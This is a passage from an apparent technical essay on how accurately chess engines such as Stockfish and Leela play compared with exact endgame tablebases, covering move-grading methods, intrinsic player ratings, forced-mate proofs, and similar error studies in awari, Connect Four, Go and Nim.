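An opponent without tables may also return the half-point through its own mistake a few moves later, which an opponent with tables won't do. In Laskos's tests in *Lc0 v18 rc2 for 2080 Syzygy implementation* (2018), Stockfish 8 played the winning side of 50 six-piece positions without tables against three defenders that had them. It failed to win 13 against Leela, 15 against another copy of Stockfish 8 and 23 against a newer Stockfish. With only 50 positions, the differences between the defenders could be due to chance, but Stockfish 8 clearly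 missed many wins. Matches against an opponent with tables therefore probably overstate how many half-points six-piece mistakes lose in games where neither side has tables.

### Leela and the "won" ending

Other engines have gained more from tables than Stockfish. A contributor to xr_a_y's *syzygy tablebases elo gain* (2019) reports that tables gained the engine Topple about 25 Elo. *The 17th Top Chess Engine Championship* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2020) describes a game in which the engine Winter, which had no tables, gave away a draw with a king move against an opponent that had been making little progress.

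Leela's first attempt to use tablebases, in August 2018, sometimes made its results worse. Version 0.17 could look up whether a position was a win, draw or loss, but not the distance to the next capture or pawn move. It looked up positions only immediately after a capture or pawn move, when the 50-move counter is at zero (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.17.0-rc1 has been released*, 2018).

Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* describes how Leela might give up material in a seven-piece position where it had a large advantage. It rated its chance of winning that position at 99%, but giving up the material led to a six-piece position that the tables listed as won, for a chance of 100%. It then had to win the six-piece ending largely without help, and that ending could be much harder. The developers wrote that it was "not rare" for Leela to draw or lose such games when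 it would have done better without tables, although the tables still improved its play on average.

The network's 99% partly reflected how well Leela could play the position, whereas the tables' 100% assumed perfect play, which Leela couldn't manage.

If both positions were theoretical wins, a tablebase test would count the later move that threw away the win but miss the earlier decision that made that mistake likely.

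Version 0.18 added the distance tables, according to Leela Chess Zero's *v0.18.0 rc1*, and the problem in six-piece endings seems to have gone away. Laskos then had Leela play 400 won six-piece positions against Stockfish 8, with both engines using tables, and Leela won them all.

Laskos tested Leela in whole games against Stockfish 8 at 0.2 seconds a move. Leela scored 32.5% with tablebases and 26.9% without, a difference of 47 Elo. Each score comes from 1,000 games, so the 95% margin on the difference is about 26 Elo either way. Even at the low end, Leela gained more than the roughly 15 Elo that Stockfish gained from tablebases at the time, though the conditions were different.

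### Why so many mistakes cost so few points

Stockfish 15 gained 2.7 Elo from using six-piece tablebases, while Sadmine and colleagues found that Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in about 1.5% of four-piece positions. By a rough calculation, these results are far apart.

Suppose one game in five reaches an ending with six or fewer pieces and the result still at stake, and the copy without tables then has to make 20 decisions in which it could go wrong, an average of four per game. With an error rate of 1.5%, it would make six mistakes per hundred games. If each mistake lost half a point, the copy with tables would score 53%, an advantage of about 21 Elo. The version 17.1 result would imply an error rate of about 0.09%, or 0.19% at the top of the margin of error. These rates depend on the assumed number of decisions and ignore the other effects of using tables, but they show that Stockfish must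 make mistakes far less often in matches than it did in the test.

Search is probably the main reason. The 1.5% rate is for Stockfish without search, and even the follow-up test allowed only 400 positions per move. The Stockfish project uses a round figure of a million positions a second in its own calculations. At that speed, the 0.1 seconds a player receives for each move is enough to search 100,000 positions, 250 times as many as in the follow-up test.

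The exhaustive tests also concentrated on three- and four-piece endings, which matter little in matches, and weighted rare and common positions equally. Even the 2018–2020 version, which had no neural network, got no measurable benefit from four-piece tables.

Most games between engines also have a clear favourite before the tables apply. Leela in 2018, for example, was much weaker in late endgames than in the rest of the game. With tables and one second a move, it scored 86.8% against a weaker engine, Arasan, in games from ordinary openings, but only 45.5% from a set of late endgame positions. Both results come from just 100 games, but the gap is too large to be chance. In ordinary games, Leela was often so far ahead by the endgame that its weakness there had little effect on its score.

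Leela's weakness in endings lost it many points when the games started from won positions. Laskos had Leela play the winning side of 50 six-piece positions without tablebases, against a Stockfish that had them. Leela won 6, drew 38 and lost 6, scoring 50% where perfect play would have scored 100%.

An engine can gain little from tables and still evaluate endgames incorrectly. Christopher Whittington argues in the 2021 discussion that Stockfish's endgame knowledge must already be as powerful as a six-piece tablebase. Another contributor, Sesse, disagrees, pointing to drawn endgames in which one side is a pawn or two ahead. Stockfish often wrongly gives that side a clear advantage. But it still holds the draw when it plays the worse side, and tables can't help it win with the better side because the position is drawn. The error loses no points in a match, but it misleads anyone using Stockfish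 to find out whether the position is a win.

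## Can a deeper search replace the exact answer?

A deeper search catches most of the mistakes that a shallow one makes, and even a mediocre engine can rank players in roughly the right order. But neither can guarantee that a particular move is correct, because the engine checking the move may make the same mistake as the player. The exception is when the search finds a forced checkmate, which proves the result of a position however many pieces are on the board.

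Complete tablebases stop at seven pieces. To grade moves in larger positions, people let an engine search for much longer than the player did. They calculate the centipawn loss of the player's move from the engine's scores and count the move as a mistake if the loss is large enough. The grading engine can be the same engine as the player or a different one.

Graders need a threshold because two engines often choose different moves that both win. But a grader using a threshold misses some mistakes. In the pawn race where d4 wins and Kb3 only draws, Leela's network scored the two resulting positions just 0.04 apart on a scale from −1 to +1, and it scored the draw higher.

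Tablebases can test how accurately a deeper search grades moves. The search grades a player's moves in positions with up to seven pieces, without tablebase access. Comparing its grades with the exact results then shows how many mistakes it missed and how many correct moves it marked as mistakes.

### How many mistakes the referee can share

The mistake counts that Haque and colleagues published for Leela set limits on what such a test would find. Suppose a search with 1,600 simulations is used to check the moves of a search with 400, and both use the strong 2021 network. In the six four-piece endings, the 400-simulation search makes 714 mistakes and the 1,600-simulation search makes 89.

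Wherever the player is wrong and the referee is right, they must have chosen different moves. A grader who looks into every disagreement, with no threshold, will therefore find the mistake. The referee can hide a mistake only where it errs too. Writing *E* for the set of positions in which a search errs,

$$\frac{|E_{400}\cap E_{1600}|}{|E_{400}|} \;\le\; \frac{|E_{1600}|}{|E_{400}|} = \frac{89}{714} \approx 12.5\%$$

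| Ending | Mistakes, 400 simulations | Mistakes, 1,600 simulations | Largest possible shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQkr | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| KPkp | 423 | 52 | 12% |
| KPkr | 196 | 26 | 13% |
| KQkq | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| KPkq | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| All six four-piece endings | 714 | 89 | 12.5% |
| KQRkq (1% sample) | about 712 | about 231 | about 32% |

KRkr is missing from the list because neither search made a mistake there. The KQRkq counts come from the published error rates of 0.086% and 0.028%.

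These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the longer search errs only where the shorter one did, but some of its mistakes may be new. In drawn KQkq positions, the number of mistakes rose from 6 at 400 simulations to 9 at 800, so grading with the 800-simulation search would have marked at least three correct moves as mistakes. When both searches err in the same position, they may also choose different wrong moves, and the disagreement would alert the grader.

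The overlap also has a lower bound. Haque and colleagues list 19 four-piece positions and 27 KQRkq positions in which the policy was right and all three searches were wrong, so the searches share at least 2.7% of the four-piece mistakes and 3.8% of the KQRkq mistakes. The real overlap is probably much larger because, according to the thesis, in most cases where a deeper search was wrong, the policy and the smaller searches were wrong too. If that holds for more than half of the 89 four-piece mistakes, adding the 19 listed positions gives at least 64 shared mistakes, which would put the four-piece overlap between 9% and 12.5%.

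A deeper search is a less reliable substitute for the exact answer when its search advantage is smaller. With 800 simulations instead of 1,600, the upper bound rises to 35% in the four-piece endings and 60% in KQRkq.

The same calculation works for two different engines, but it can give a useless answer. In the 2023 comparison without search, Leela erred in 0.88% of four-piece positions and Stockfish in 1.48%, so Leela could have made at most 59% of Stockfish's mistakes. Stockfish erred often enough that it could have made all of Leela's mistakes, so the calculation sets no limit in that direction. Two engines built so differently may well share far fewer mistakes, but finding out requires comparing them position by position.

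Applying any of these percentages to positions with eight or more pieces is risky. The bound varies from 2% to 31% among four-piece endings alone, and it is higher still in KQRkq. Free tablebases go up to seven pieces, so a grader could at least measure the overlap in many five-, six- and seven-piece endings and see whether it keeps growing.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

If the two searches erred independently, they would almost never err together. With 714 and 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, the expected number of shared mistakes is

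$$\frac{714 \times 89}{20{,}633{,}233} \approx 0.003$$

The actual number of shared mistakes is at least 19, more than 6,000 times as many as independence predicts. In the KQRkq sample, independence predicts about 0.2 shared mistakes and there are at least 27. Some positions are hard for any player, and here both searches also rely on the same network. If the network overrates a drawn position, the error affects both searches. Agreement between several searches is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

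The referee's choice may still be wrong even after it has stopped changing. *Depth of satisficing* (2015), an essay on engine scores and human play, observes that the scores have usually stabilized by a search depth of about 20. But in one KQRkq position, Leela kept preferring a drawing move from 3,753 simulations to 80,187.

### Can a weaker engine grade world champions?

People were arguing about using fallible engines to judge play well before Leela existed. In 2006, Guid and Bratko's *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* used the engine Crafty to compare fourteen world champions from different eras. Crafty searched more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 world championship games, starting at move 12, to a depth of 12 plies (13 in the endgame). Each champion's score was the average centipawn loss, converted to pawns.

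They left out moves where both scores were more than two pawns from equality, because a player who is winning easily may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 0.1008 pawns. Vladimir Kramnik followed with 0.1058, and the first official champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, came last with 0.2300. Capablanca also had the simplest positions, and after an adjustment for difficulty, Kramnik came first.

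Many readers objected that Crafty was rated only about 2620, lower than some of the players it was used to judge. Riis (2006), a computer scientist, argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* that the method measures how closely a player resembles Crafty, and that Crafty itself would top the list by definition. For example, in a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov played a bishop move to h6 that Riis calls crushing. At 12 plies, Crafty scored the move more than two pawns below its own choice and ranked it outside its top twenty.

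Guid and Bratko's reply, which appeared on the same page as the criticism by Riis, uses a small model. Suppose every position has one best move and *n* inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p* and the referee with probability *p<sub>c</sub>*. Their mistakes are independent, and each inferior move is equally likely. The referee then credits the player with the best move in this share of positions:

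$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

With ten inferior moves and a referee that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are too low, but the players are still ranked correctly, and the third player gains no advantage from being exactly as strong as the referee.

The formula can be rearranged to show how weak the referee may be:

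$$p' = \frac{1-p_c}{n} + p\left(p_c - \frac{1-p_c}{n}\right)$$

The ranking is correct whenever the last bracket is positive, which means $p_c > 1/(n+1)$. With ten inferior moves, the referee only has to be right more often than a random mover, which is right about 9% of the time. A bad referee brings the players' scores closer together, so ranking them takes more positions.

### Ranking players and certifying moves

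The same model shows why a referee that ranks players correctly can still be unreliable on single moves. For the player who is right 90% of the time, the referee disagrees with the move in 36.7% of positions, but the move is wrong in only 9.7%. Nearly three quarters of the disagreements are therefore false alarms, so a disagreement doesn't reliably show that a particular move was a mistake. The ranking still holds because, averaged over thousands of moves, false alarms lower every player's score in a similar way.

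Agreement looks much better in the model. When the player and the referee choose the same move, it is the best move 99.5% of the time. But this depends entirely on their mistakes being independent. Suppose another player is right 80% of the time, and whenever it errs, the referee makes the same mistake. The two then agree in 90% of positions, 70% where both are right and 20% where both are wrong. Ranking players by their agreement with the referee would put this player far above the stronger one, at 90% against 63.3%. Yet only 78% of the moves they agree on are best, compared with 80% of the player's moves overall, so agreement would, if anything, be slight evidence against a move.

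Crafty and the human champions it was used to grade probably made mostly different mistakes. A long Leela search shares many of its mistakes with the short Leela search it is used to grade.

Later tests support Guid and Bratko's claim about ranking players. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger engine or a deeper search would be unlikely to change the order of players whose scores differ significantly. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes the tests behind this conclusion. Guid and Bratko drew 100 samples of 500 positions and graded them at depths from 2 to 12 plies. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. Three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, also ranked Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz at every depth.

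The choice of referee engine did affect the ranking of players who were close. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at all depths, while Rybka 3 reversed that order at almost all of them. Bobby Fischer also did considerably better under Rybka 3. The engines' agreement on the clear cases is good evidence for those rankings, though all the engines could share a bias toward simple positions like Capablanca's.

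The engines often differed on single positions. Guid and Bratko had ten of them search one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca to 12 plies. The scores ranged from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. Five engines favoured one side, four favoured the other, and one gave exactly zero. Such small scores suggest that the position is a draw but can't prove it. If it is a draw, none of the engines misjudged the result.

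### Intrinsic ratings

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth built a more elaborate way to rate players by their moves. They wanted the engine judging the moves to be "relatively omniscient", meaning far stronger than the players, and used Rybka 3 at a reported depth of 13. It scored up to 50 moves per position, whereas Guid and Bratko had recorded only the leading moves and the one played. This took six to eight hours of processor time per game.

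Their model predicts how often a player of a given strength will choose each move. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of choosing the best move and *p<sub>i</sub>* that of a move whose score is lower by δ, then

$$p_i = p_0^{\,\exp\left((\delta/s)^c\right)}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1. The parameter *s* describes how well the player notices small differences in score, and *c* describes how reliably the player avoids poor moves. The difference δ is measured on a logarithmic scale, because people pay less attention to a given difference when one side is already far ahead.

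For example, in an equal position with only two moves, one of them a full pawn worse, the values fitted to games from 2006 to 2009 predict that players rated 2700 find the better move about 89% of the time and players rated 1600 about 79%.

To rate a set of moves, the method finds the values of *s* and *c* that fit them best and works out the average error (AE) that such a player would make on a standard set of positions. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, converts this to a rating with a straight line:

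$$\text{rating} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{AE}$$

The method needs many moves to give a precise rating. Regan rates the 2700-level players of 2006 to 2009 at 2690, with a range of 2632 to 2748, from 7,032 moves. Capablanca's 431 moves in the 1921 championship match give a rating of 2808, with a wider range of 2633 to 2982. A single move would give almost no information about a player's strength, and the rating formula was not designed to determine whether that move was correct.

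With an average error of zero, the formula gives 3571. Regan therefore puts perfect play below 3600, "at least from the vantage" of Rybka 3 at that depth. That qualification matters because an average error of zero means never choosing a move that Rybka scores lower than its top move. A perfect player who found a winning move that Rybka underrated would be marked down for it. Regan and Haworth also estimate that Rybka played at only about 2650 to 2700 at this depth, below the best human players in their data. Regan fitted the line only to players rated 2200 to 2700.

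Regan also gives an argument that doesn't depend on Rybka. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the player's average score would be 1%. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a gap of

$$400 \log_{10} 99 \approx 798 \text{ points}$$

and so to a rating of about 3598 for the perfect opponent. But one draw in fifty is an assumption. At one in five hundred, the limit would be about 4000. *depth of satisficing* gave a limit below 3500 in 2015, when the best engines were rated above 3200, and called them "arguably measurably close to perfection". Some lists have since rated Stockfish above 4000. Those lists come from games between engines and aren't on the human scale, so they don't refute the estimate, but they are a reason not to treat it as a measurement of the distance to perfect play.

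### A forced mate is a proof

A score of +5 pawns is an estimate, and a longer search may reverse it. A forced mate is proven by a tree of moves in which the winner has an answer to every legal reply and every line ends in checkmate. The program can skip the winner's other moves, but it must check every defence. If the tree is complete, the position is a win however many pieces are on the board. A forced line into a position that a tablebase lists as won is just as certain, as long as the 50-move rule doesn't make it a draw.

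Anyone can check such a tree without trusting the network that helped find it. If the defender has three replies each time in a mate in 15, there are 3<sup>14</sup>, or about 4.8 million, lines to verify, which a computer can do easily.

An engine usually prints one line rather than the whole tree, and even that line can be faulty. In a sample run in *matetrack*, a project that tests mate-finding, Stockfish 16 searched 10,000 positions on each problem and printed 600 defective lines. Some defective lines stop too early or allow a draw. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240615-1006* (2024) records that since June 2024 the Stockfish project has automatically checked on 2,000 positions that the mating lines are legal, have the right length and end in mate. This check covers the printed line but not every other defence.

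Forced mates are more useful for proving that a move is correct than for proving that it is a mistake. A move that leads to a forced mate is certainly correct. To prove that another move threw away the win, one must show that the opponent can now at least draw. A search that finds no mate doesn't show this, because the mate may lie deeper. The proof is complete only if the opponent can force mate or a draw, for example by stalemate.

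### The puzzle Leela couldn't solve

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested both engines on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composition by Gijs van Breukelen. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts with a knight check on f6 and lets Black take the knight two moves later. The original version contains an error that lets Black escape mate, so the main test used a corrected version in which White mates in 15.

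Leela examined 60 million positions in the corrected puzzle without finding the mate. It scored the winning check at −5.60 pawns, worse than three other moves. Its policy assigned a probability of 7.4% to the check and 15.8% to a knight capture on e3, and 92.5% of the search then went to the capture.

When Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela the first move, a check, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. In the failed attempt, it had examined about 4.4 million positions after that move. If the check had kept its 7.4% share of the search, a total of about 75 million positions might have been enough. This estimate is rough because the share can change during the search, but it suggests that the failure came as much from how Leela divided its search among moves as from how it evaluated positions.

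Stockfish 14 found the mate at a nominal depth of 37, after searching about 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. It examined about 30 times as many positions as Leela, but Leela had about 34 times as much computing power, by the conversion ratio that Maharaj and colleagues took from tournament hardware.

Stockfish would still have given the wrong answer if someone had stopped its search early. In the original version of the puzzle, which is also a win for White, its top five moves at depth 30 didn't include the winning check. Its top move scored −2.84 and its fifth −4.40, so it rated the winning check at least a pawn and a half below a losing move. At depth 39, it scored the check at +3.99.

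 That score was still an estimate. In the corrected version, the mate in 15 left nothing to estimate.

### How many known mates Stockfish finds

Plaskett's puzzle is a single position, but vondele's *matetrack* is a public collection of such problems. It lists 6,554 positions with known forced mates, from mate in 1 to mate in 126 and with 4 to 32 pieces on the board. The list had to be corrected because the earlier version contained illegal positions, one definite draw, five likely draws and some wrong mate lengths.

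Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) reports a test on 24 August 2026 in which a development version of Stockfish found 3,700 of the 6,554 mates, or 56%, with a limit of a million positions per problem. It found the shortest known mate in 2,457 cases. The version just before it found 3,202 mates in total. The gain came from a change to how the search extends and skips lines. On a separate set of 280 longer problems, the same change reduced the number of mates found from 165 to 128. Earlier that month, Stockfish had found about 3,100 of the 6,554, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026).

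The missing 44% are positions where a proof exists but a short search by Stockfish didn't find it. This isn't an error rate, because an engine can choose a winning move for its high score without seeing the mate, and many of these problems were composed to be difficult.

A mate that Stockfish finds may also be longer than necessary. *Stockfish and a forced-mate problem it cannot solve* describes a composed mate in nine moves. Stockfish found a mate in 13 after a few minutes and one in 12 after a couple of hours, but not the intended solution. The mate in 13 is enough for grading by result.

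The strongest engine isn't necessarily the best at finding proofs. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11* (September 2026), Uski gave several engines ten seconds on six processor cores for each of the 600 longest mates in the collection. Stockfish 19 found 243, Stockfish 18 found 268 and Stockfish 11, which has no neural network, found 288. Uski attributes Stockfish 11's better result to speed, since it examines about three times as many positions a second as Stockfish 19.

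Huntsman, an engine that specializes in finding mates, solved 443 of the same 600. In an earlier test on the full collection, described in *Huntsman and Stockfish matetrack*, Uski gave it ten seconds per position, and it found 6,294 of the 6,554 mates. With a limit of a million positions instead, it found 4,650, which was still 950 more than Stockfish did in August. A grader who suspects a forced win in a position beyond the tablebases would therefore do better to try a specialist like Huntsman as well as the highest-rated engine.

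## Do strong programs also err in other games with exact answers?

Strong programs also err in other games with exact answers, so such mistakes aren't unique to chess endgames. Two top programs made mistakes throughout their games of awari, a board game that researchers later solved completely, and the Go program KataGo loses some endgames that it should win. In Connect Four, networks can score almost perfectly in games and still misjudge many positions.

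### Awari, graded from the first move

In awari, an old African game, two players sow 48 stones around a board of twelve pits, and whoever captures more than 24 wins. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari Is Solved*, worked backward through all 889 billion positions, much as tablebase builders do in chess, which took 144 processors 51 hours. They found that awari is a draw with perfect play.

They then graded the eight games that MARVIN and SOFTWARI, two programs of world-champion standard, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. MARVIN chose a correct move 82% of the time and SOFTWARI 87%, though people had expected both to be nearly perfect. MARVIN won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves.

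This count is stricter than the one used for chess. Romein and Bal call a move wrong if it gives up a single stone, even if the player is still winning afterwards. Their annotated games give the exact score after every wrong move, so the moves can be regraded by the chess definition. Of the 60 wrong moves, 30 changed the result, 15 by each program, or about 8% of the 194 moves each made. Leaving out lost positions, as the chess tests do, would make the rate higher.

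Both programs had complete databases for positions with up to 34 stones, and the games stopped once they reached such a position. All the mistakes therefore came earlier, some as early as the third move and some in the programs' prepared openings. Chess tablebases don't cover that part of a game. The awari positions also come from real play rather than from a list of all legal positions.

The database also showed that the human experts had misjudged the deciding game. SOFTWARI drew level three times after move six, but according to the original tournament report, an error on that move left it at least two stones behind for the rest of the game.

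Eight games between two programs from long before AlphaZero show that a program can be the best in the world, and seem close to perfect to everyone watching, yet still make moves that worsen its result while the board is full. We can't infer from these games how often Leela or Stockfish errs in the middle of a chess game.

### Near-perfect results, inaccurate evaluations

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. A solver can find the exact result of any position. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs with networks of many sizes and played them against a perfect opponent based on the solver. With 300 simulations a move, the program with the largest network came within 10 Elo points of the perfect opponent, which corresponds to an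 expected score of at least 48.6%.

They also tested the networks without search on positions from games played with random moves. They measured the error in each position as $(z-v)^2$, as in AlphaZero's training, but with the solver's exact result as *z*.

As the networks grew, the average error fell slightly and then rose again. The policy did improve with size, but its choices stayed far from the solver's. The test was demanding because only the fastest win counted as correct.

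A strong program can avoid most of the positions it would play badly. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. The large Connect Four programs are close to being champions, but their networks are not experts. Testing a program against a tablebase on all legal positions measures how close it is to being an expert, while its rating mostly reflects how close it is to being a champion.

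*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) also distinguishes superhuman from perfect play. It studies Connect Four and Chomp, a game where players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and the one who eats the poisoned corner loses. An exact solver grades the moves, so a program can have a high win rate and still fail the test for perfect play. The design suits the question well, but both games are far smaller than chess.

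The Connect Four result suggests that a higher rating may not always mean fewer tablebase mistakes in chess. However, Leela's strong 2021 network made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, both with and without search.

### Does rarity in training explain the errors?

Haque and colleagues suggested that Leela made some of its mistakes because the positions were rare in its training, but they didn't count the training positions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted training positions for Connect Four and three other games.

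A few positions turn up constantly and most turn up hardly ever. If *n* is a position's place in a list sorted from most to least common, its frequency is roughly

$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with α between about 0.8 and 1 in Connect Four and Pentago (another game about lining up pieces). At α = 1, the thousandth position on the list comes up a thousandth as often as the first. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, follows from the way games branch. Suppose players choose at random among *b* moves each turn. After *k* plies there are $b^k$ possible positions, and each occurs in one game out of $b^k$. The number of positions that are at least this common is also of the order of $b^k$, so frequency falls in proportion to rank.

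Neumann and Gros then compared the networks' values in Connect Four with the solver's exact results. The networks' errors tended to be larger in rarer positions, even though these were easier for the solver, whose computing time fell exponentially as positions became rarer.

This fits how Leela plays without search, making mistakes in some positions that a short search settles. But in Connect Four, rare positions are also late positions, so the graph can't separate the effect of rarity from other effects of being near the end of the game. The study also measured value errors, whereas the mistakes Haque and colleagues counted without search come from the policy.

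Neumann and Gros cite some more direct evidence from chess, an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on positions from human games. One network saw common positions as often as they occurred in the games, while another was trained on data in which every position had the same chance of appearing. The second network solved more puzzles, so changing the frequencies changed how well the network played, although the test did not use a tablebase.

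### When larger networks get worse

Checkers and Oware, a version of awari, have a different structure. Players keep removing pieces until almost none are left, so many games end in the same few positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two opposing kings on a checkers board. As a result, some late positions are among the most common in training. When Oware positions are ranked by how often they appear in training, late positions make up more than 80% of the list from about the 164th onward.

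In both games, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then played worse. To find out why, Neumann and Gros split Oware positions into early and late ones. The largest networks had the lowest error on late positions and the highest on early ones. During training, the largest network first improved on early positions, then plateaued, and finally got worse, while its error on late positions kept falling. The gains on late positions didn't make up for the losses on early ones, because search can handle a nearly empty board anyway.

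They propose that the results of early positions change as the program gets stronger, so the network has to keep relearning them, while the results of late positions are nearly fixed. A large network might therefore retain many late positions and forget some important early ones. They call this mechanism hypothetical, and removing the late part of each game from the training data didn't solve the problem. In 2022, Neumann and Gros had instead blamed Oware's input format, which gives the network whole numbers of seeds rather than zeros and ones.

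The Oware data also show that frequency alone can't explain the errors. Around the point where late positions begin to dominate the list, neighbouring positions are about equally common, yet the error of all but the largest networks jumps by as much as ten times. The errors in this part of the study are measured against the results of the program's own games, which may contain mistakes, and not against exact answers.

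Chess probably doesn't have the same problem. Checkmate can happen with many pieces still on the board, so Neumann and Gros don't count chess among the games that narrow to a small set of endings. If chess games rarely reach three or four pieces, those endings will be rare in training, the opposite of Oware. If the frequency explanation is right, Leela's network should then be relatively weak in them. Testing this would require a similar count for Leela's training games.

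### Go endgames don't shrink

Chess tablebases are possible because captures leave fewer pieces, and so fewer positions to cover. In Go, players add stones to surround territory, and the board is usually still crowded at the end, so there is no small set of final positions from which to build a table. Haque and colleagues call chess a converging game and Go a diverging one.

Some Go endgames have exact answers for another reason. Late in the game, safe stones can divide the board into regions that no longer affect one another. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, used a solver by Müller that takes advantage of this:

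1. Identify the stones that the opponent can't capture and the territory they enclose.
2. Split what remains into separate regions.
3. Search each region on its own. The search has to include several moves in a row by the same player, because the opponent may be busy elsewhere.
4. Work out how much each move gains, which the theory calls its incentive. If one incentive beats or equals all the others, play that move. If some can't be compared, search the candidates together.

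Searching the regions separately takes far less computation than searching the whole board, so the solver can handle puzzles with solutions of more than 60 moves.

Husna started with 22 puzzles from a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from a position of this kind, then swapped colours and won again. Husna also tested versions of the puzzles with clearer borders between the regions, and positions from games that the solver had played out perfectly. The table gives the average share of correct moves over five runs, as reported in *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025).

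| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Weak, 100 simulations | Strong, 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one large puzzle | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

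The rates depend heavily on the choice of positions. Most of the original and modified puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the last two rows often have four to ten. As with chess, a random-mover baseline would make the rows easier to compare.

Husna then had KataGo play whole endings against the solver. Starting from 120 winning positions in the perfect games, KataGo won 109 and lost 11, while the solver won all 120. (KataGo ran 100 simulations per move according to the thesis, but 500 according to the later paper.) KataGo had chosen correctly 98.3% of the time in single positions, yet it lost 9% of the games it started from a winning position. The 11 losses may come from fewer than 11 separate weaknesses, because all the positions come from playing out nine puzzles, and consecutive positions in a game are very similar.

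Some of the mistakes have a pattern. KataGo often chooses a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move, and it makes mistakes in long corridors of open points. It also seems to play for any win rather than for the most valuable move. In the 345 simplified positions where one incentive was best, the strong network without search always kept the best possible result, but it chose a move with the best incentive in only 73%. This is similar to a chess program keeping a win without hurrying towards mate.

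KataGo and Leela share AlphaZero's basic method, so these Go puzzles are the closest parallel to the chess tests. The results support the view that the method itself leaves mistakes in a program's play. The error rates don't apply to chess, because people composed the puzzles to be hard and half a point decides each one.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 exactly solved problems about whether a group of stones on a full-size board can be saved from capture. Running KataGo on these problems would show whether it also errs in fights that don't depend on counting half points.

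### Winning moves that search never finds

In one of the original puzzles, White's only winning move is K1. KataGo's policy gave K1 about 10%, against 35%, 17% and 11% for three losing moves. Husna extended the search past 200,000 simulations, and KataGo switched among the three losing moves without ever choosing K1. It put White's chance of winning at 30 to 34%, when the true figure is 100%.

In another puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with 1,600 simulations but returned to a losing one when given more, much as Leela did in its worst five-piece position. The strong network's success rate on all the original puzzles also rose and then fell as the search grew. This decline is weak evidence that more search harms play, since each puzzle counts for 4.5 percentage points and KataGo's choices varied from run to run. Husna and Müller suspect that several of the correct choices were luck.

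Nim provides a more extreme case. Players take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule gives perfect play: write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. The player to move can win whenever the sum isn't zero, by making it zero. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9,

$$1\oplus3\oplus5\oplus5\oplus9=11, \qquad 1\oplus3\oplus5\oplus5\oplus2=0$$

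so taking seven from the last heap wins, and nothing else does. The AlphaZero-style program that Zhou and Riis trained gave 97.4% of its policy to taking eight. After more than 4 million simulations it still hadn't found the right move, to which it had given only about nine of them. Yet the game it trained on, with five heaps, has just 3,840 positions. With seven heaps, the network's judgement of who was winning was barely better than a coin toss.

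Nim is difficult for the networks because the answer depends on parity. The sum is zero only if every binary column contains an even number of ones, so changing one counter can reverse the answer, and seeing most of the board gives no hint of it. Zhou and Riis tested this explanation in two ways. Replacing the networks with lookup tables made the policy about twice as accurate on five heaps but hardly improved the value estimates. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes parity from the game, and the network then learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Their network was small, and they don't claim that no network could master Nim.

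Chess positions rarely depend on parity alone, but some endgames come close. In zugzwang, a player loses only because it is their turn to move. Zhou and Riis gave Leela a pawn ending built to imitate a small game of Nim. Leela's policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. Its value estimates favoured the winning move, with a 90% chance of winning against 18% for the losing one, and the search found the right move after only a few positions. Zugzwang could still be one reason why Leela's policy did worst with a pawn on each side in the 2021 tablebase test. One way to check would be to count how many of those 20,884 mistakes occurred in zugzwang positions.

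## Do the errors extend to chess positions with no exact answer?

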